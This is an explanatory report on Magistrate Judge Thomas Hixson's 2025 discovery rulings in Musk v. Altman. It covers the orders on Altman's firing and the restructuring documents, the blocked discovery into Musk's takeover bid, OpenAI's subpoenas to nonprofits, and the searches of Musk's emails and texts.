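# Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson's 2025 Discovery Rulings in Musk v. Altman

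## The lawsuit and the judge who handled its evidence disputes

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit in the federal district court in Oakland, California, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had given it money. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. The defendants include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman; its president, Greg Brockman; and Microsoft, a major investor. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. For much of the year before that, the two sides fought over which documents each had to hand over, whose files they had to search, and which outsiders had to testify. These disputes were part of discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other and from outsiders. In the second half of 2025, the disputes went to Thomas Hixson, a magistrate judge,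 who handles matters that the district judge refers to him.

### Who sued whom

Musk first sued in a San Francisco state court in February 2024 and moved to federal court that August. In November he filed an expanded complaint with twenty-six claims. It added two plaintiffs (Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, and xAI, Musk's own AI company) and several defendants, including Microsoft. District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the case, recounted this history in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

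The central claim was breach of charitable trust, which means failing to use money for the charitable purpose it was accepted for. Musk says Altman and Brockman won his donations by promising to put people over profit, then used them to build a for-profit business. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that Musk says he gave on the condition that OpenAI would be open source, sharing its technology freely, and would remain a nonprofit. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers treated it as undisputed that he gave more than $44 million, but coverage of the verdict, such as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), puts the total at $38 million.

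No gift agreement sets out those terms, so Musk relied on emails. In June 2015 Altman described a nonprofit "for the good of the world" and Musk answered, "Agree on all." In September 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit structure, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. Gonzalez Rogers called his chances on this claim a toss-up. Without a formal agreement, the claim depended heavily on what turned up in the defendants' files, which is a good part of why the discovery disputes mattered.

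Musk alleged that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach of trust. He and xAI also brought antitrust claims, including one that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund competitors. The antitrust claims had an early setback when Gonzalez Rogers gave little weight to the three news articles xAI had filed with its motion as evidence of the alleged boycott.

OpenAI countersued Musk and xAI on April 9, 2025. OpenAI (2025) alleged a campaign of press attacks, hostile posts to Musk's more than 200 million followers, harassing legal claims and a sham takeover bid. The alleged sham was a $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI's assets that a group led by Musk had made that February. OpenAI asked the court to stop the campaign and hold Musk responsible for the damage.

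In OpenAI's version of the founding story, Musk pledged $1 billion and paid far less. He favored a for-profit company in 2017, provided that he ran it and owned most of it, and he left the board in February 2018 after his co-founders refused. OpenAI also said that he knew about its for-profit arm before it was announced in March 2019, turned down a stake and raised no objection. Gonzalez Rogers let the counterclaims stand on August 12, 2025. In the same order, she permanently dismissed three of Musk's claims, two of them for civil racketeering, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

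### The first phase and its timetable

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to bar OpenAI from restructuring while the suit was pending. She thought the public had an interest in a quick answer, but that the whole case was unlikely to be ready for trial before 2027 or 2028. She therefore offered a trial that fall on the charitable-trust claim, and perhaps the related contract claims, on condition that everything else wait.

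On April 4 she set trial for March 2026 and put the antitrust claims on hold indefinitely, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. Daily Journal's *Judge allows key fraud claim in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft* (2025) reports that a month later she narrowed the suit but let the fraud claims go forward, with trial in two phases. The first phase covers the claims on this fast track.

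The claims in the lawsuit changed over time. Fraud was still at issue in January 2026, when Gonzalez Rogers said at a hearing that a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not convert to a for-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). Only three claims reached trial: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else) and, against Microsoft, aiding and abetting. OpenAI's counterclaims were postponed along with some of Musk's claims, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

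The schedule left about eleven months to search a decade of emails, texts and board papers, question witnesses and argue over whether the case should go to a jury at all. Such a short schedule meant that delay favored whoever held the documents. Because the claims had been split, both sides could also object that a request concerned only a postponed claim and could wait. Neither side let disputes go easily. In July 2025 Gonzalez Rogers struck 16 of OpenAI's defenses in two pages and criticized both sides for how they had handled the case, according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* (2025).

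Hixson took over partway through the case, after another magistrate judge recused, or withdrew, on June 24, 2025. *Another Musk Case, Another Judge Recusal* (Koenig, 2025) described this as the latest withdrawal by a federal judge from a case involving Musk. By July 10, Hixson had ordered OpenAI to provide documents about its board's firing of Altman, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025).

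### How a discovery dispute runs

Discovery starts without a judge, when one side sends the other a written request, such as one for all messages about OpenAI's 2019 for-profit arm. The other side normally has thirty days to respond, and it can object that the request is too broad, that the material is irrelevant, or that attorney-client privilege protects it. The lawyers then have to discuss any objections with each other.

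If talks fail, the side that wants the material typically files a motion to compel, which asks the court to order someone to hand over evidence or testify. Gonzalez Rogers's standing instructions called for a joint letter, with a statement from the lawyers that they had first conferred in person or by video. But in June 2025 OpenAI filed its own letter, and Musk's lawyers asked Gonzalez Rogers to strike it. Once a dispute reaches the magistrate judge, he considers both positions, sometimes after a hearing, and issues an order.

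Discovery disputes can move quickly. In *X Corp. v. Apple*, a separate suit in Texas, two Musk companies filed a motion to compel on January 5, 2026. The district judge referred it three days later, OpenAI objected on January 16, and the hearing took place on January 21, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026), issued the next day.

Most objections concern relevance and proportionality, the two tests in Federal Rule 26. Evidence is relevant if it bears on a claim or defense. An email in which Musk discusses a for-profit OpenAI is relevant, while one about rocket engines almost certainly isn't. Evidence is proportional if it is worth the burden of producing it, so a judge might order a search of three executives' mailboxes for 2017 but refuse a search of every employee's mailbox for ten years.

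A party may also have to produce documents that somebody else holds, because Federal Rule 34 covers documents in the party's possession, custody or control. For example, a client who has a legal right to get his tax file from his accountant controls that file.

An ordinary document request doesn't bind people outside the suit. To compel them, a party needs a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony, such as one ordering a former OpenAI executive to turn over her notes. Witnesses usually testify in a deposition, where lawyers question someone, such as a former director, under oath before trial while a court reporter records every word.

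Whoever loses before the magistrate judge has fourteen days to object to the district judge, Gonzalez Rogers. She overturns a discovery order only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law, which in practice means a plain mistake about the facts or a misreading of the rules, not just a decision she would have made differently. This gave Hixson nearly the final say, and Gonzalez Rogers showed little patience with people who challenged such rulings. In November 2025 she admonished an OpenAI co-founder for contesting a magistrate judge's order, as Koenig reported in *'Exercise More Restraint,' Judge Tells OpenAI Co-Founder* (2025).

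### From one side's files to the public record

Each side can give documents to the other without making them public. In a suit like this, the court usually issues a protective order early on that lets each side mark material confidential. The other side may then use that material only for the case and show it only to a limited circle of lawyers, experts and court staff.

The document may first become public when a lawyer attaches it to a court filing, because filings are open by default. Anyone who wants to keep it secret has to ask the judge to seal it and give reasons. Good cause is enough for papers attached to an ordinary discovery motion, but federal courts in California require compelling reasons if the motion could decide the case, and embarrassment to a company often doesn't meet that standard. If the judge refuses to seal a document, or unseals it later, the public can read it.

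A batch of records came out this way around January 2026, as the judge was deciding whether the case should go to trial. It included emails, texts and a 2017 diary entry by Brockman about a possible shift to a for-profit model, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Judge Clears Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit for March Jury Trial*. In March 2026, a different magistrate judge granted a motion to compel production of the diary in a copyright suit against OpenAI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

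Documents can also become public at trial, generally when lawyers show them to a jury in open court, but the judge decides what the jury may see. Gonzalez Rogers excluded OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, partly because nobody from that office would be there for cross-examination. She also excluded some of the evidence about the law firm WilmerHale's investigation of Altman's firing. An order to produce a document therefore does not prove that the jury or the public saw it.

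The case made a great deal of information public. The trial record included hundreds of exhibits and 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses, by Local News Matters' count. Anyone could listen on the court's YouTube channel from May 4, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026) notice. Gerrit De Vynck, who covered the trial for *The Washington Post*, told Bennett and Holmes in *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that discovery and the trial had revealed detailed information about the personal investments of people like Altman.

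### The verdict and the appeal

Timing had been on the agenda for a while. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), dated March 16, Gonzalez Rogers directed the jury to decide whether Musk had filed each claim within its time limit. She also ruled out splitting the trial, then changed her mind in April. Liability would come first and remedies afterwards, if necessary, and the jury would only advise her, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. (That split concerned the stages of one trial. It left the 2025 division between expedited and postponed claims as it was.)

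On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had brought his charitable-trust and unjust-enrichment claims too late, so the claim against Microsoft failed too. Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, for which Musk had sought $134 billion.

The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI had set out to prove that any harm took place before 2021. The issue went to trial because the two sides disagreed about what Musk knew of the for-profit plans and when he knew it. De Vynck told Bennett and Holmes that Musk testified he had been only half paying attention and had read just the first page of some documents people sent him. The jury never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust.

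Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality," according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The appeal looks hard to win. Appeals courts rarely disturb findings of fact, such as when Musk found out, and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported this one, as DW reported. An appeal also normally has to wait until the trial court has disposed of every claim, and the postponed claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still open. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, told reporters he expected to ask for the court's approval to appeal before those claims were resolved.

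As of early December 2026, there are no public reports that Musk has filed a notice of appeal, though a filing can easily go unreported. xAI's July appeal to the Ninth Circuit, covered in MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), is in a different case.

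## Which subjects were relevant: Altman's firing, the restructuring and Musk's bid

Three of Hixson's rulings in the summer of 2025 depended mainly on relevance. He ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about Altman's firing and about its plans to restructure, but he did not, for the time being, let OpenAI get more discovery on Musk's takeover bid. This account of all three rulings relies on press reports, which cover the results better than the reasons.

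### The firing, the conflicts and the contract

OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Musk asked for documents about the episode, and on July 9, 2025 Hixson ordered OpenAI to hand them over. He agreed that they were relevant to the charitable-trust and fraud claims, as Eslinger (2025) reported in *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*. He also granted Musk's request for material on alleged conflicts of interest involving Altman and Brockman, according to MLex. The press reports don't include OpenAI's objections.

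Altman's firing in 2023 was probably relevant to promises from 2015 or 2017 because the directors who fired him sat on the nonprofit's board, and their job was to protect its mission. If they thought he was getting in the way of that mission, Musk could use their reasons as evidence that Altman had strayed from the purpose of the donations. The link to fraud is weaker, because the board's opinion of Altman in 2023 is poor evidence of what he intended six years earlier. But Musk only had to show that the documents were relevant to a claim, which is much easier than proving the claim. The relevance of the alleged conflicts of interest is easier to see, because if Altman or Brockman stood to profit from companies that did business with OpenAI, that would support Musk's argument that the charity was run for private gain.

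Musk claimed that OpenAI had broken a contract with him, and OpenAI denied that any contract existed. Hixson told Musk to produce the documents that would prove the contract existed. Both sides also had to turn over financial and corporate documents that they had been reluctant to share, according to *US judge orders OpenAI, Musk to share key documents* (Miller, 2025).

OpenAI needed to know before trial whether Musk had any such documents to support his contract claim, and it would help OpenAI if he had none. The contract theory doesn't seem to have lasted. When OpenAI later asked Gonzalez Rogers to throw out the case before trial, it attacked claims for breach of charitable trust, two kinds of fraud and unjust enrichment, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

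### The restructuring plans

OpenAI's restructuring plans changed while the two sides were arguing over them. By May 2025 it had dropped its original for-profit transition, but Law360 reported that Musk pressed on with an amended complaint. In September OpenAI disclosed that it would shortly close a "substantially different" recapitalization, a new division of ownership in the company, as it later reminded the court (OpenAI, 2026).

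On September 9, Hixson ordered OpenAI to produce key planning documents about its for-profit shift. OpenAI had argued that the information deserved protection because it could influence future takeover bids by Musk or investments by Microsoft. Hixson rejected both arguments, according to *OpenAI Can't Keep For-Profit Shift Docs From Musk* (Koenig, 2025).

OpenAI had reason to worry about disclosing its internal plans. Musk ran a competitor and had tried to buy OpenAI's assets seven months earlier, so he could have used the plans to decide what to offer next time. Microsoft's position was also awkward because it was both an investor and a co-defendant. Its lawyers might see documents from the case that an investor would want to read before agreeing to terms.

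However, these arguments concern the harm from disclosure, not whether the documents were relevant. Musk was suing over OpenAI's move toward a for-profit structure, and few documents could be closer to that subject than the plans for the move. Federal law also has no general privilege for commercially sensitive papers. Courts usually address such concerns with a protective order, though Koenig doesn't report whether Hixson reasoned this way.

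The deal closed in October and left Microsoft with a 27% stake, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match*.

### The fight over Meta's documents

OpenAI was the party seeking evidence about the takeover bid. It had called the bid a sham in its counterclaim and wanted to know who else had been involved. In June 2025 it subpoenaed Meta for documents about any role Meta had played. Meta objected in July. OpenAI then asked for a court order in a filing on August 21, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI lawyers question Meta's role in Elon Musk's $97B takeover bid*.

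OpenAI had a specific lead because, according to CTV News' *Musk sought Zuckerberg help for OpenAI bid, court filing shows*, Musk had disclosed under oath that he had communicated with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about financing or investing in the bid. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the bidders' letter of intent, which set out their offer.

Meta called the request "overly burdensome" and relied heavily on the fact that it never joined the bid, arguing that its files could hold no evidence of coordination with Musk. Meta also argued that if it had exchanged messages with the companies that did join, OpenAI should get them from those companies, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg*.

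Meta's first argument is weak. Even if Meta declined to join the bid, it may still have the invitation, and what Musk told Zuckerberg could help show whether the bid was serious. The second argument is much stronger. Musk and xAI were already parties to the lawsuit and had to answer document requests, so it made sense to try them before Meta, which was not a party.

Musk's lawyers backed Meta in a filing on August 26, saying that Musk and xAI had already given OpenAI their documents on the bid and that OpenAI's "expansive discovery" had nothing to do with the current phase of the case. OpenAI answered that its requests were targeted and "span weeks, not years," Reuters reported. Musk's side had explained the shortage of documents by saying that the bidders mostly talked rather than wrote. OpenAI argued that if that was true, it had even more need to question Musk, the other bidders and a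 representative of xAI under oath.

That's a good argument for depositions, but it does little to justify the Meta subpoena. If Musk and Zuckerberg settled things by phone, Meta's files wouldn't contain much either.

Hixson sided with Musk and Meta, blocking further discovery into Musk's bid and ruling that the offer, and any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg, must wait (Koenig, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, August 29, 2025).

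### Why the bid had to wait

The simplest explanation is the timetable. The firing and the restructuring were relevant to the claims Gonzalez Rogers had expedited, while the bid mattered most to OpenAI's counterclaims, which were on hold. Trial was about seven months away, and every deposition of a co-bidder would have taken time the lawyers needed for the first phase.

OpenAI also seems to have overreached. A judge had allowed it to pursue discovery on Musk's acquisition efforts and his past plans for the company, but in August the judge said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening" (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

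Field names neither the judge nor the order, but the remark very probably comes from Hixson's August ruling. The month and subject match. The result does too, since Koenig described Hixson as blocking *further* discovery on the bid, which suggests some had already occurred. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed, also said that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI for its conduct in discovery, and Hixson was the magistrate judge on the case by then. Without the text of the order, this remains an inference.

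If it's right, Hixson at first let OpenAI ask about the bid, then changed his mind when he saw how far OpenAI meant to go. The August ruling would then be at least as much about proportionality as about relevance.

The bid had some relevance to the first phase. Musk wanted the jury to believe that he wanted OpenAI to remain a charity, and OpenAI could point out that he had tried to buy its assets while running a rival. Before trial, Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to exclude all evidence about xAI's business, its bid and its chatbot, Grok. She refused to exclude all of it. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), dated March 25, she called his involvement in xAI "highly relevant" because his credibility and possible financial motives were at issue. But she wouldn't allow a mini-trial about xAI or the details of its articles of incorporation.

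The bid came up at trial anyway, partly because Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination on April 30, 2026, which allowed wide-ranging evidence about the offer (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*). The next day, Gonzalez Rogers criticized one of the lawyers, Marc Toberoff, for eliciting "waste of time" testimony on the subject (Atkins, 2026, *Don't 'Throw' Young Attys Under Bus, Judge Warns Musk Atty*).

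### The subpoenas to nonprofits

Unlike Meta, most of the other outsiders that OpenAI subpoenaed could not easily afford to fight. In the Musk case, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (NBC News, 2025). One was Encode, a three-person group that worked on SB 53, California's AI transparency law. OpenAI served Encode and Calvin, its general counsel, in early August, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Another was The Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee is its founder, Tyler Johnston. He learned of his subpoena on August 19, when his roommate texted him that a man was at the door with legal papers.

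Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests to Encode, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduced them. Several concerned whether Musk had helped set up Encode, given it money or coordinated with it. OpenAI also went well beyond Musk, requesting the name of every funder, with dates and amounts, everything Encode had on OpenAI's governance, and all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI." The last request covered the February 2025 letter of intent and any other bid for OpenAI.

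Both men denied that Musk funded them, and Johnston said he would have been happy to answer if that had been OpenAI's only question. Calvin objected to handing over private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics while California was still debating the bill. Johnston said that complying would in effect have given OpenAI a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had talked to about the restructuring. His organization had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. He told Field that insurers then refused to cover it, at least one of them because of the OpenAI-Musk dispute.

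Kwon called the subpoenas a routine step. He said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk without fully disclosing who funded it, and that The Midas Project had campaigned against the restructuring Musk was trying to stop. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was backing the groups. Kwon said the demand for "all" documents on SB 53 was standard opening language, which lawyers on both sides then negotiate down.

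Kwon is right that broad first drafts are normal in big lawsuits, and OpenAI could fairly ask a group that had filed a brief in the case whether Musk was paying for it. But neither point explains why OpenAI needed Encode's papers on a state bill. Negotiating also costs money, which matters a great deal to an organization with one employee. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the approach might suit a fight between giants but was "really oppressive" toward nonprofits. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

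The August ruling should have weakened OpenAI's position. The request about the letter of intent concerned the subject Hixson had postponed, and the questions about Musk's hidden backing were more relevant to OpenAI's counterclaim about a harassment campaign than to the first phase. But the ruling didn't cancel the subpoenas, and OpenAI served another on the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, on October 2.

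The judge's words, as Field quotes them, concern discovery on the bid generally, and there's no sign that he specifically had nonprofits such as Encode in mind. Some critics have read too much into the remark. Mowshowitz wrote as if the judge had admonished OpenAI over requests like those to Encode.

In fact, there is no public report that Hixson ever ruled on the nonprofit subpoenas, and he may never have had to. Once the recipient of a subpoena objects in writing, the sender has to ask a court to enforce it. Calvin said that he objected and OpenAI never replied. By mid-October Kwon was saying that Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to discuss the rest, and that discovery was now closed. (A dispute over Johnston's papers might not have gone to Hixson first in any case. Fights over a subpoena normally start in the federal court where the recipient has to comply,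 and Johnston lived in Oklahoma.)

### What became public

OpenAI lost its motion against Meta, but the court unsealed messages between Musk and Zuckerberg, which Rogelberg reported in March 2026. On February 3, 2025, a week before the date on the letter of intent, Zuckerberg texted Musk about DOGE, the federal cost-cutting effort that Musk was leading. He said his teams were on alert to take down posts that doxxed or threatened Musk's staff. Musk replied with a heart and asked whether Zuckerberg would consider joining him and others in "bidding on the OpenAI IP [intellectual property]." Zuckerberg preferred to discuss it "live," and Musk suggested calling the next day.

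The texts are consistent with what Musk's lawyers had said, that the bidders preferred to talk. They also weaken Meta's claim that its files could hold nothing relevant, since Zuckerberg used his phone for his side of the conversation.

It isn't clear who produced the private messages between Musk and Zuckerberg. Rogelberg reports only that the defendants listed several of them as trial exhibits. Musk is the more likely source, because he had already disclosed his contact with Zuckerberg under oath and his lawyers said he had handed over his documents on the bid, while Hixson had just put off discovery from Meta. Musk's lawyers wanted to keep the messages out of the trial, arguing that they had nothing to do with his claims and that OpenAI only wanted to stir up dislike of Musk through his association with Zuckerberg.

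Gonzalez Rogers allowed questions about Musk's political activities when they concerned attempts to use political power against competitors like OpenAI, but she warned the lawyers not to overdo it.

Musk did better on the firing. After the board removed Altman, the law firm WilmerHale investigated. Musk, who had fought for documents about the firing in July 2025, asked Gonzalez Rogers to exclude the investigation and its findings. He argued that the evidence was hearsay and unfairly prejudicial, and that OpenAI had disclosed privileged material selectively. She let witnesses testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied, because the two sides would then have had to argue over the investigation's quality. She also saw no basis for admitting the resulting board resolutions or the press release about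 the findings.

Musk lost a smaller point in the same order. His lawyers had questioned Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who fired Altman, about a *Wall Street Journal* article on his removal. Gonzalez Rogers excluded the testimony that drew on the article because nobody who wrote it would testify. But she allowed testimony about an *Economist* article that McCauley had written with another former director, Helen Toner.

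### Microsoft's part

No public reports describe a discovery ruling by Hixson directed at Microsoft, though one may exist, since minor discovery orders often go unreported. In the September dispute, Microsoft appears only as a possible investor whose decisions OpenAI's documents might affect. Microsoft faced only the aiding-and-abetting claim at trial, so Musk had fewer reasons to fight over its files than over OpenAI's.

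Musk's side got a deposition from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2025, and the court later unsealed parts of it, according to *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026). The known disputes over Microsoft's evidence came later and went to Gonzalez Rogers. In March 2026, for example, she let Musk's damages expert testify about Microsoft's gains even though he hadn't calculated how much of them came from Microsoft's own alleged misconduct.

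## What Musk had to search: company email accounts and text messages

OpenAI also complained about missing evidence, and it had more success with those complaints than with its request for Meta's files. On July 1, 2025, Hixson ruled that Musk had to produce emails from his accounts at the companies he runs. On September 22, days before Musk's deposition, he ordered Musk and two close associates to review all their messages with one another.

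### Email accounts at Musk's companies

Musk has business email accounts at several companies, including Tesla and SpaceX, neither of which was a party to the lawsuit. Hixson ruled that the emails were not in the hands of third parties and that Musk had to produce them, according to Mealey's *Musk's Business Emails Subject To Email Discovery In AI Suit* (2025). A later Texas ruling cites the order for the finding that Musk controls the accounts. Neither source gives much of Hixson's reasoning.

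Suppose that in early 2018 Musk used his Tesla account to tell a colleague that OpenAI could never raise enough money as a nonprofit. That email would clearly be relevant. Tesla owns the server and probably the email, but Rule 34 also covers documents that a party controls without owning. Federal courts in California define control as the legal right to get documents on demand. Musk could open his mailbox whenever he liked, and as Tesla's chief executive he had authority over its records that an ordinary employee lacks. So OpenAI could ask Musk for the email without subpoenaing Tesla.

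Musk's Tesla email account was an obvious place to search. Messages shown at trial suggest he thought OpenAI had almost no chance against Google DeepMind, particularly if he concentrated on AI at Tesla, according to techyes' *Musk asked Shivon Zilis to stay 'close and friendly' with OpenAI* (2026).

Musk appears from the ruling to have objected that the emails belonged to companies OpenAI hadn't asked for them. The objection has some merit. Tesla is a publicly traded company with its own board, lawyers and confidential information. Its chief executive is supposed to use his powers for the company, and it isn't obvious that this includes handing over its emails in a personal lawsuit. If a Tesla accountant sued her landlord, a judge would be unlikely to let the landlord search Tesla's files through her. If OpenAI had subpoenaed Tesla, the company could also have objected for itself.

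But the accountant would need somebody's permission to release the files, and it's hard to say whose permission Musk would have needed. OpenAI also asked only for his own mailbox. If Musk had won, any executive with two jobs could have made a message harder to get by choosing which account to send it from.

Under the ruling, OpenAI would still need a subpoena to get emails that weren't in Musk's account, such as those between two Tesla engineers who discussed OpenAI without copying him. Press reports don't identify any trial exhibit as coming from Musk's Tesla or SpaceX accounts.

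### The texts with Zilis and Birchall

The second dispute concerned Zilis and Jared Birchall, who both work closely with Musk. Zilis, the former OpenAI board member, is an executive at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and the mother of four of his children. Birchall runs Musk's family office, which manages his money. Zilis had joined the suit as a plaintiff in 2024, but only Musk and xAI brought the May 2025 complaint, according to OpenAI's October summary judgment motion (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI therefore subpoenaed her messages and Birchall's.

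Gizmodo's *It's Getting Ugly* reported that OpenAI's lawyers called Zilis "a conduit between Musk and OpenAI's co-founders," including in talks about a 2017 restructuring that would have given Musk a large stake. If her messages showed Musk bargaining for that stake, they would undercut his claim that he had always wanted OpenAI to be a charity.

On September 3, 2025, OpenAI told the court that neither Zilis nor Birchall had complied with the subpoenas. It accused them of a "repeated failure to honor commitments" and of not reporting their progress honestly. The two admitted delays in collecting Birchall's texts and Zilis's Gmail messages but said they were making progress, according to MLex's *OpenAI says Musk associates Zilis, Birchall must produce documents as depositions loom* (2025). OpenAI wanted the messages within 72 hours. It wanted any witness who missed the deadline to sit for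 an extra deposition before the main one.

Musk's lawyers replied that the two had already provided large numbers of texts and emails and shouldn't have to sit for two depositions each. They said the court should move the depositions if the rest wasn't ready. Trial was about six months away, and every postponement left OpenAI less time to follow up on the testimony, so this answer was less reasonable than it would have been in a slower case. Hixson didn't rule immediately but told the pair's lawyers to file a status update by that Friday, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Takes Aim at Elon Musk's Baby Mama in Legal Showdown*. There is no public report of a ruling on the 72-hour request, and the September 22 order may have made the request moot.

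In that order, Hixson found that Musk's production of texts with Zilis and Birchall was insufficient and unreasonably slow. Besides setting a deadline, he ordered the three to search all messages between them instead of looking for specific terms. Swift (2025), in *Musk texts face close US court scrutiny after OpenAI cites 'paltry' production*, called this a rare step.

OpenAI (2026) quoted parts of the order in a brief it later filed in Texas. According to the brief, Hixson found that Musk's lawyers had "not been transparent in their handling of the document productions" and that "something has likely gone significantly wrong" with the text messages. OpenAI's quotation leaves out some words around Musk's name, so the second remark may also cover other people's texts.

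### Why search terms weren't enough

Lawyers normally find relevant messages by agreeing on search terms, such as "OpenAI," "Altman" and "nonprofit." Software finds every document that contains at least one of them, and people review only those. This works fairly well for email because people tend to name what they are discussing and write in sentences.

Texts are harder to search by keyword than emails. Someone might ask, "Did he agree?" and get the answer, "Not yet, wants more equity." That exchange could be about OpenAI's restructuring, but none of the three search terms would find it. A search may also find one message but miss the important reply. Searching for "OpenAI" would find Musk's text asking Zuckerberg to join the takeover bid, but it could miss Zuckerberg's answer that he preferred to talk live. Lawyers can reduce the problem by reviewing the whole day's conversation around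 each hit, but that doesn't help if no message that day contains a search term.

Judges rarely order a full search, because somebody has to read everything. Two people who text daily for eight years can produce tens of thousands of messages, most of them irrelevant to the case. A full search is also intrusive, unusually so here because Musk and Zilis have children together and Birchall handles Musk's private affairs. But Hixson limited the search to messages among these three people, and he did not order them to give OpenAI every message. Their own lawyers would normally read the results first and hand over only what was relevant and not privileged.

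Hixson had just said that Musk's lawyers weren't being transparent, and that probably mattered as well. When lawyers use search terms, the other side has to trust them to collect the right phones, run the agreed terms and report honestly on what they found, so a longer list of terms wouldn't have solved much.

Missing texts can be easy to detect because each person in a conversation has a copy. When Twitter sued Musk in 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, it pointed to messages that other people had produced and Musk hadn't. It also used his phone logs and noted gaps at times when he was probably texting, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery. The judge found "glaring deficiencies" in how Musk and his lawyers had handled a request for his and Birchall's texts, Fortune (2022) reported. It isn't clear whether Hixson relied on the same kinds of evidence.

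### The messages that came out

OpenAI was still pressing Musk and Zilis for more after the September order. MLex's *Former OpenAI board member Zilis releases chats with Musk* (2025) reports that this dispute was ongoing on October 2, when the court unsealed a 2018 text exchange between the two about Musk's decision to leave OpenAI. There is no public report of how the dispute ended. OpenAI filed its summary judgment motion on October 17, so it had less than four weeks after the order to use anything from the new search in the motion.

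More of their messages came out at trial, where Zilis testified in May 2026. The evidence showed that she had been a go-between for Musk and OpenAI's leaders from 2017 to 2023, according to IBTimes UK's *The Trust Game*. In one exchange, Musk wanted her to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI to keep information coming. She apparently sent him updates, including some about OpenAI's for-profit plans.

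William Savitt, one of OpenAI's lawyers, pointed out that Musk hadn't objected to what he heard about those plans at the time. Musk answered that he had no problem with a capped for-profit, a company that limits what its investors can earn. That answer may have helped him on timing by letting him say the real betrayal came later, but it fits badly with the condition he says he put on his donations. The verdict depended on timing, but there's no way to tell how much these messages affected it.

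People outside the case also can't tell whether OpenAI got them because of the September order. Zilis was producing documents under her own subpoena before that order, and Musk's side said it had already handed over many texts and emails. The Daily Beast reported that a text between Altman and Zilis in a court filing came from her production, but that doesn't tie it to any order. The 2018 exchange became public only ten days after Hixson's ruling, and the court first had to receive it under seal and decide to unseal it, so OpenAI more likely had it before the ruling.

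### The Texas court follows the email ruling

In August 2025, Musk's companies X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Texas over the deal that put ChatGPT on the iPhone. OpenAI again wanted Musk's Tesla and SpaceX emails, but this time Musk himself was not a plaintiff.

X and xAI said the emails were outside their custody and control, and their lawyers pointed out that they didn't represent Tesla or SpaceX. X later said OpenAI should subpoena those two companies directly. It argued that Musk hadn't brought the case, though OpenAI might "wish to pretend that Mr. Musk and his companies are one and the same," according to MLex's *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit* (2026).

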